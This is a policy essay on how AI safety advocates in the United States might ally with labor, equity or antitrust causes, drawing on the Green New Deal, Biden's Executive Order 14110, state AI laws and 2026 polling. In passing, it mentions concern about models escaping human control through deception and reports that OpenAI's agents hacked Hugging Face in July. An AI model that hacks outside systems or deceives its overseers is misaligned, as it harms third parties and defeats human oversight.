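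AI safety advocates could ally with workers and professions that AI threatens. Supporters of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, had already sought help from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Such an alliance could win popular support for slowing AI development, but it would make safety harder to present to Republican officials as a pro-technology policy. If safety advocates instead allied with technology companies and their friends in government, a public backlash against AI could hurt the advocates too.

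The third option is to stay out of party alliances and offer technical policies to both sides. Leicht warned that this could leave safety with no politician willing to take political risks for it. A slowdown in development or a large international agency would need strong political support, which technical arguments alone are unlikely to produce. Neutrality is also hard to maintain, because if a few safety groups openly take a side, the other party may stop trusting the rest.

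Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, have tried a version of this option. Carson leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI safeguards. In late 2025 the two men founded Public First, which backs candidates from both parties who favor AI rules. It works through a Democratic campaign fund called Jobs and Democracy and a Republican one called Defending Our Values. Each party hears an argument suited to its own voters. This differs from bundling because neither party has to accept the other's program.

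### The populist right

Leicht expected jobs to divide Republicans as well. Trump's coalition included technology investors who wanted rapid progress, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, and populists who had promised to protect American workers. The two sides had fought over visas for skilled foreign workers in December 2024, and the investors had mostly won.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has since written bills with Democrats on AI testing, layoffs and chatbots for children. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. Sanders quotes the same statement in the moratorium bill. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, took up AI regulation out of concern for children.

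These Republicans also join AI safety to other causes, but to a different set. They agree with Sanders about the power of technology companies and often about jobs. They do not share the progressive interest in racial equity or climate change, and the laws they propose usually protect particular groups, such as children and laid-off workers, rather than expand union rights.

### What Biden put in Executive Order 14110

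*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, came closer to a Green New Deal than any other federal AI policy. Its eight principles covered safety, innovation and competition, workers, equity and civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

| Part | What Biden ordered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security (section 4) | Developers report on their most powerful models; agencies write testing guidelines and study risks to infrastructure | Reporting was compulsory for companies |
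| Competition (5.3) | Agencies promote competition and help small firms | The Federal Trade Commission was only "encouraged" to act |
| Workers (6) | Reports on job losses, and best practices for employers | Mostly advisory |
| Equity and civil rights (7) | Agencies coordinate against discrimination and study AI in courts, prisons and policing | Mostly enforcement of existing law, and guidance |

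The safety part centered on a reporting duty for developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their security, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws). Biden was concerned about models that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that could escape human control through deception.

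The safety part was the most demanding. In the 2019 Green New Deal resolution, the social promises were at least as detailed as the energy plans. The items on workers and competition required little of AI companies, but they gave critics more to object to. Equity was closer to the main subject than health care had been to decarbonization, because AI itself causes the harm when a hiring program is biased.

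The equity agenda did lead to some binding rules. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the order had produced a final rule that applied nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs, and guidance on how agencies use AI to decide on benefits.

### From emergency powers to "Radical Leftwing ideas"

Republicans in Congress first objected that Biden had imposed the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry. According to Axios (2023), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that he had not used the same powers to speed up permits for chip factories.

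Nancy Mace of South Carolina made a similar complaint at a hearing that December. Her opening remarks, published by the House Oversight Committee, listed "unchecked algorithmic bias" among the dangers of AI, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. She seems to have accepted that AI can discriminate, but in the committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), she still objected to the emergency powers, which she thought set a dangerous precedent.

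Trump attacked the order on different grounds. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). The July 2024 Republican platform combined the two complaints, accusing Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

That same month, the dispute spread to a bipartisan bill that would have given a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, which tested models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* lists three Democrats, three Republicans and an independent as the bill's main sponsors. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it.

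Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, called it a "radical AI Safety Institute," MeriTalk reported. Cruz complained in part that NIST's guidance on AI risks covered misinformation, environmental damage and "systemic biases." The committee approved the bill but also accepted an amendment from Cruz against federal rules requiring AI to be "designed in an equitable way," according to the newsletter Transformer. Congress never passed the bill.

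Two attacks from the right are the clearest sign that the other causes hurt AI safety. Cruz used NIST's work on bias and the environment to attack an institute that tested models for dangerous abilities. A column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, went further and urged Trump to ban "equity, climate, 'algorithmic justice,' and 'AI safety' goals" connected with the order, treating safety as another left-wing goal.

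### Why Trump revoked the order

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to IoT World Today, the same document canceled dozens of Biden policies, many of them on diversity programs, climate change or the border. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas."

The official explanation was mostly about regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) criticized "unnecessary government control" and burdens on companies, and included one sentence on ideological bias. Conservative activists put more emphasis on equity. MRC Free Speech America (2025) wrote that Biden's team had revealed its intentions by tying AI policy to "radical ideas like equity".

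Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, blamed Biden's methods, saying in *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that so much unilateral action had "quickly politicized this issue" and ended the momentum for a bipartisan law. Thierer opposes most AI regulation, so he had reason to fault the order, but a president can revoke a narrow order as easily as a broad one, without a vote in Congress.

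What Trump's officials kept is better evidence than what they said.

| Biden's policy | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025; still tests models for national security risks |
| Compulsory reports on powerful models | Ended |
| NIST's framework for managing AI risks | Kept, but Trump's July 2025 AI plan called for removing misinformation, diversity and climate change |
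| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Rewritten in April 2025, with risk checks for high-impact uses |
| Research on AI and jobs | Continued through a planned research hub at the Labor Department |
| Equity | Reversed |
| Competition | Officials were to review Biden-era Federal Trade Commission cases that might burden AI companies |

Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) reported that the White House gave its budget office 60 days to revise the rules for agencies. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that the January order was a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

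Trump ended the reporting duty even though it had nothing to do with equity, so opposition to regulation mattered in its own right. But a general dislike of regulation would not explain why his officials also went through a voluntary risk framework to remove references to diversity and climate change. Nor would it explain the July 2025 order described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which added a requirement that language models sold to the government follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality."

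Objections to equity therefore explain some of the attacks and most of what Trump's officials later removed from the surviving policies. Trump would probably have revoked Biden's order without them, because he was canceling Biden's orders in bulk and Republicans had opposed the reporting duty before they said much about equity. Testing survived in some form, and so did research on jobs, which suggests that Republican officials could accept both once the policies were no longer Biden's.

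### Narrower laws and bipartisan bills

States have since passed the main American laws on severe AI risks, while Congress has mostly debated whether to override them.

| Measure | Main contents | Support by party | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote on state AI laws, July 2025 | Removed a ban on most state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill | 99 to 1; a Republican cast the only vote against removal | The ban did not become law |
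| California SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, audits, and lawsuits by the state | Passed by a Democratic legislature | Vetoed by a Democratic governor |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | 29 to 8 in the Senate, which had ten Republicans | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
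| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Passed by a Democratic legislature | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing of advanced models before release | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | Not enacted |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly reports from employers on layoffs due to AI | Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat | Not enacted |
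| Great American AI Act | Audits of leading AI companies; a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | One Republican and one Democratic author | Draft published in June |
| Senate negotiators' bill | A duty of care for AI companies, power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws | Under negotiation in September | Not enacted |

Senators agreed less than the 99-to-1 vote suggests. The House had already passed the ban as part of the tax bill, without any Democratic votes. Cruz worked out a softer version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she abandoned it because she thought it would stop states from protecting children, musicians and conservatives. Once the ban was certain to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it.

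The campaign against the ban is still a useful alternative to bundling. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes a coalition of more than 130 groups working on children's safety, consumer protection and responsible innovation. Ed Markey, who had sponsored the Green New Deal in the Senate, joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell on an amendment to delete the ban. These opponents could each reject the ban for their own reasons, without having to support each other's policies.

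SB 1047 shows that a narrow bill can fail too. It had no program for labor or equity, and Governor Gavin Newsom's veto was not partisan, since he and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, are both Democrats. Several large AI companies had opposed the bill. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored how people would use them. When Wiener tried again with SB 53, he dropped the audits and the strictest liability rules, and the new bill passed because of these lighter demands on companies rather than because it covered fewer subjects.

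New York's RAISE Act had the strongest support from both parties. Democrats held 41 seats in the state Senate, so at least 17 of the 58 votes in favor came from Republicans. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York Republicans evidently did not see published safety plans as a left-wing cause, although voting for a bill carries little political risk for the minority in a chamber that Democrats control.

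These laws could still lose their force. In December 2025, Trump told federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to consider withholding money from states that keep them. Congress could also override these laws, as both broad federal proposals from 2026 would.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act on June 4. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft's three-year freeze on state laws, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about "dangers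 of advanced AI".

This was also a bundle, but with an item for the right instead of the left. The freeze on state laws served the same purpose as the pause in environmental rules that Marshall and colleagues tested in their climate experiment, a concession to conservatives that drove liberals away. In exchange, the Senate negotiators offered a stronger safety policy. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that their draft would let the federal government stop the release of a dangerous model. From January, a bill that overrides state laws will need Democratic leaders to bring it to a vote, and a bill that leaves them in place will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

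## What AI safety would risk by joining each cause

When the Green New Deal appeared, Democrats and Republicans had already disagreed about climate change for about twenty years, so the plan's name could widen the gap only a little. The parties are much closer together on AI, so safety advocates have more agreement to lose if their cause becomes associated with one party.

### The partisan gap on AI in late 2026

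Americans in general are uneasy about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with different wordings, and in each one more people had a negative view than a positive one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

From 2021, Pew found Republicans more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the parties were about even, at 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

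Newer polls show a gap on how fast AI is moving and how dangerous it is. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers the seriousness of the risks, and YouGov (2026) had asked about speed a few months earlier. The parties differ less on policy, judging by a Vanderbilt University poll in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) and an AI Policy Institute poll in Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

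| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (May–June 2026) | YouGov | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious (September 2026) | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| The government should review the most advanced models before release | Miami Herald | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| In favor of regulating AI (March 2026) | Axios | 56% | 61% | -5 |

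For comparison, the Yale and George Mason survey of April 2026 implies gaps of about 31 points on regulating carbon dioxide and 59 points on making global warming a priority.

Support for safety rules is so broad that it must include many Republicans. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. If Republicans made up 30 percent of the sample and every opponent was a Republican, 70 percent of Republicans would still not be opposed. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, found that majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach.

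The Green New Deal's history is a reason for caution about such numbers. In December 2018, 64 percent of Republicans supported it, but few of them knew whose plan it was. Most of these AI questions also name no party or bill.

The gap on speed grew from 5 points to 22 between early June and late September. Trump had come out against a slowdown by then, so Republicans may have been following a party cue. But the two pollsters used different wordings and answer options, which could explain part of the change.

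Over a longer period, the change appears to have been on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives had this worry in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. The Green New Deal differed in that its support held steady among Democrats and fell among Republicans.

Liberals may be reacting partly to who is in power. Trump is promoting AI, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate it effectively. If so, the gap could narrow or reverse under a Democratic president.

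Neither party has a clear advantage in public trust on AI yet. AP-NORC found that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), registered voters preferred Democrats on AI by 42 percent to 29 percent. But the poll counted "no difference" between the parties only when respondents volunteered it. The 13-point lead was also almost the same as the Democrats' 12-point lead in the race for the House, so many voters were probably just naming the party they preferred at the time.

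### How AI bills became partisan in the states

The most detailed research on this question covers state legislatures before ChatGPT came out. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), the political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They looked for four triggers of party conflict: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who testifies, and which established policy area the bill falls into.

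When legislators were asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. The parties disagreed more about how the government should respond. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and Republicans were 31 points less supportive of giving the government more AI expertise.

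Only about 43 Democrats took part, so the true gap on formal regulation, measured at 29 points, could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46. It is still a problem for a narrow safety bill as well as a broad one, because testing advanced models takes government experts whether or not the bill mentions unions.

In 2019 a Republican in Idaho sponsored a bill that required proof of no bias in the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Opponents disputed that there was any racial bias, so the bill's supporters dropped the requirement and began to talk about transparency instead. The legislature then voted unanimously to open the software's documents to the public.

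In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote.

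Yet in 2022 Colorado also restricted facial recognition, with some Republican support, although racial bias was one of the reasons for the bill. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor of it. No academics testified on the insurance bill, and ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes.

These cases suggest that a focus on race makes a party split more likely but not certain. They cannot isolate the effect of that focus, because the Illinois amendment and the Colorado insurance law also put new duties on businesses. In addition, Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law.

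An experiment could separate these influences by randomly pairing an AI safety policy with a labor, equity or antitrust measure, or by changing only which party sponsors the policy. Nobody appears to have published an experiment of either kind.

### Which harms move people to act

The closest available evidence is a British trial from March 2026 by the Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements. The group had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored highest on the index, at 100. Job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores appear to be relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

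This supports the advocates of bundling in one respect, since warning of extinction seems a poor way to recruit people. But the trial compared single harms, not packages of them. Someone who signs a petition because of a data center's water use has not agreed to campaign for model testing. Environmental harm, which came first in Britain, is also a partisan issue in the United States. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to minimize AI's environmental harm.

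In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Groups that campaign on jobs or discrimination therefore have less reason to reject an alliance for fear that safety advocates will distract the public, a concern the AI Now Institute has raised.

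### Measures that address the same harm

The earlier division of the Green New Deal into direct, compensating and separate items needs a change to its compensating category before it fits AI. In climate policy, compensation goes to people such as miners, who lose their jobs because of the policy and might otherwise block it. Rules on testing advanced models delay AI companies and cost them money, but they put few people out of work. Helping workers displaced by AI itself may be fair, but it would not win over the main opponents of a safety law. A moratorium on building data centers, however, would take work away from construction workers.

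For each proposed item, advocates can ask whether a company could comply in full and still release a dangerous model. If it could, the item is an addition, and advocates have to justify it by the support it brings. Some labor laws pass this test, such as whistleblower protection, a workplace right that also helps regulators find out when a company has hidden a bad test result. A rule that data centers must hire union electricians doesn't help regulators detect dangerous models, so it is an addition.

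### Labor

Worry about jobs is the most promising basis for an alliance. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to protecting workers. Nearly the same share said this about keeping AI under human control, and the parties hardly differed on either. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, and he brought up *The Terminator* in the same interview. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 56 percent of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21 percent thought it helped.

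Democrats and Republicans differ more in how much they fear for their own jobs. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 50 percent of employed Democrats were worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32 percent of employed Republicans.

The remedies are harder to agree on. The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries; the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing. In the climate studies, Benegal and Green found little Republican support for a Democratic green jobs guarantee, and Marshall and colleagues found that redistribution neither helped nor hurt. Neither study asked about people who had lost their jobs to AI, and voters might be more generous to them.

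Adding a job guarantee to a safety bill would turn a debate about testing models into one about taxes and the size of government. Smaller measures would carry less risk, such as advance notice of layoffs or the quarterly reports that Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed. These would still be additions to the bill, but the reports already have a Republican sponsor in Hawley.

An alliance with unions could also end early, because employers can settle with them separately. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas after its 2023 strike, and those rules do not affect how anyone trains a model. The union still supported SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks, in 2024. This is only one case, but it suggests that a union may stay in an alliance after winning its own protections.

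### Equity

Equity is more closely connected to AI than to decarbonization, since a biased hiring program is itself a harm from AI. Civil rights groups also have lawyers and years of experience auditing software. Safety advocates could learn from them, and both groups want companies to let outsiders test their systems.

The evidence of a political risk is stronger here than for labor. Clearer Thinking, which runs studies on psychology and decision-making, found that people's politics had no significant effect on their overall concern about AI, but that conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Social justice measures also lowered support in the climate experiment by Marshall and colleagues. Republicans have already targeted equity in AI policy, most visibly in Trump's executive order against "woke AI".

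That order also shows that conservatives care about bias in AI when they think it is against them. A requirement to test models for unequal treatment and publish the results could cover both race and political opinion. Republicans might still reject such a rule if Democrats sponsored it.

Leaving equity out could also lose progressive support. Washington State's progressive groups refused to back the 2016 carbon tax partly because it spent nothing on poor communities. So far, Democrats have not rejected AI safety bills for this reason. The Democratic-controlled legislatures of California and New York passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act without an equity program.

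Safety advocates could also adapt the Idaho compromise, a transparency rule that lets researchers look for bias without requiring legislators to agree beforehand that it exists. Advocates could not copy it exactly, because publishing everything about a powerful model might help people misuse it. Government testers or independent auditors would have to inspect the model instead.

### Antitrust

Both parties have attacked the power of large technology companies. Trump's Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and Biden's continued the case and won it in August 2024. A bill by Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Chuck Grassley to limit how the largest platforms favor their own products passed a Senate committee 16 to 6 in January 2022 but never reached the floor. The public is receptive. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of adults had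 little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Antitrust also addresses some safety advocates' worry that one company could gain enough power from AI to escape any control. But there is no experimental evidence on how voters would react to combining antitrust with AI safety, and doing so raises a legal problem that the other two causes do not.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose three AI companies each have a new model nearly ready. Each would like to spend six more months checking whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but none wants to lose customers to the others, so they agree that nobody will release a model before March. The agreement makes customers wait for a better product, and they could sue for three times their losses.

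Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978, holding that an industry cannot justify a restraint under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Congress can pass a law to limit competition if it thinks the danger is real.

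Courts have reason to be suspicious when competitors say their cooperation serves the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Enforcers can also use antitrust law against cooperation that does serve the public. When Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California in 2019 to cut emissions by more than Trump planned to require, the Justice Department investigated them, then ended the inquiry the next year without bringing charges.

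Much safety work carries less risk. Companies can usually share methods for testing a model or warn each other about a security flaw, since this does little to reduce competition, and any company may decide on its own to delay a release. The risk grows when companies go beyond exchanging information and agree on when or whether to sell. OpenAI made one of the riskier kinds of commitment in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first.

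An informal deal with the government is only a partial solution. In September 2026 technology executives agreed with Trump on voluntary measures that include outside safety assessments, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A promise to be assessed restricts competition very little. But if the companies also agreed on release dates, approval from officials would not by itself protect them from antitrust liability, under a 1940 Supreme Court ruling about oil companies.

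Congress could solve the problem by requiring the six months of testing, so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other. It could also exempt such an agreement from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. Antitrust campaigners are likely to accept the testing rule but resist an exemption for some of the richest companies in the world. A safety group that joined them might have to stop seeking the exemption, and would then depend more heavily on Congress to require the testing.

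Breaking up the companies is riskier. Separating an AI developer from the cloud business that funds it would reduce the owner's political power, but it might also leave more developers racing each other, with less money for safety research and more sites for regulators to watch. There is little evidence about which effect would be larger. Independent audits don't raise this question, and people who distrust the companies have as much reason to want audits as people who fear the models.

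### Where the climate comparison fails

In Kathryn McConnell's experiment, the name "Green New Deal" accounted for only about a sixth of the gap between the parties. The gap in the AI polls is much smaller, so a famous partisan bill could cause most of the eventual division on AI. But a better outcome is also possible, because the Republicans in these polls who favor AI rules have no long record of opposing them to defend.

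Political money in AI is also less partisan than money from oil and gas companies, which goes mostly to Republicans. Leading the Future, a political fund with about $125 million, supports candidates of both parties who oppose strict AI rules. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, the bipartisan group on the other side of the issue. A safety bill can therefore lose Democratic votes to industry pressure even if it contains nothing that offends Republicans. Removing items on labor or equity would not have won over the companies that fought SB 1047.

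Events also move faster in AI than in climate policy. The gap on global warming as a priority has hardly changed in more than seven years, while opposition to a new local data center rose from 65 to 72 percent between March and September 2026, Claims Journal reported. That July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by the end of September Anthropic's chief executive had promised to slow down the most advanced work.

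After an AI incident, Congress might be willing to act for a few weeks, but coalitions take longer than that to build. The groups behind Washington State's 2018 carbon fee needed more than a year to agree on a plan, and Democrats spent about as long turning Build Back Better into the Inflation Reduction Act. So an incident would favor a short bill that already exists, though it could also help a larger bill if its sponsors had settled the details beforehand.

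### The risk of having too few supporters

The narrow approach also has a serious weakness. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but politicians have little to fear from that preference unless it decides votes. AI companies, by contrast, care a great deal about bills that would impose such guardrails and can afford to fight every one.

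Few people have turned out for AI safety alone. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest so far, in London in February 2026. That year, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states were organizing against data centers. The comparison favors local causes, because getting people to a meeting about their own town is easier, but it still shows where the active supporters are.

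Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument worried that it might take a crisis to make voters care more. The magazine's director of political data compared the situation to abortion, where polls gave little sign beforehand of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans. But advocates cannot base their plans on a disaster that safety laws are partly meant to prevent.

Safety groups can find some of the missing support within their own subject. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent of adults were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Misuse is already part of AI safety, so a campaign that talks about cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as loss of control reaches more people without adding provisions on wages, race or monopolies to the bill.

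For the rest, they can work alongside unions and children's groups on separate bills. More than 130 groups did something similar in 2025, when they helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws. But blocking a law requires less agreement among allies than passing one, and those groups never had to agree on what should replace the ban.
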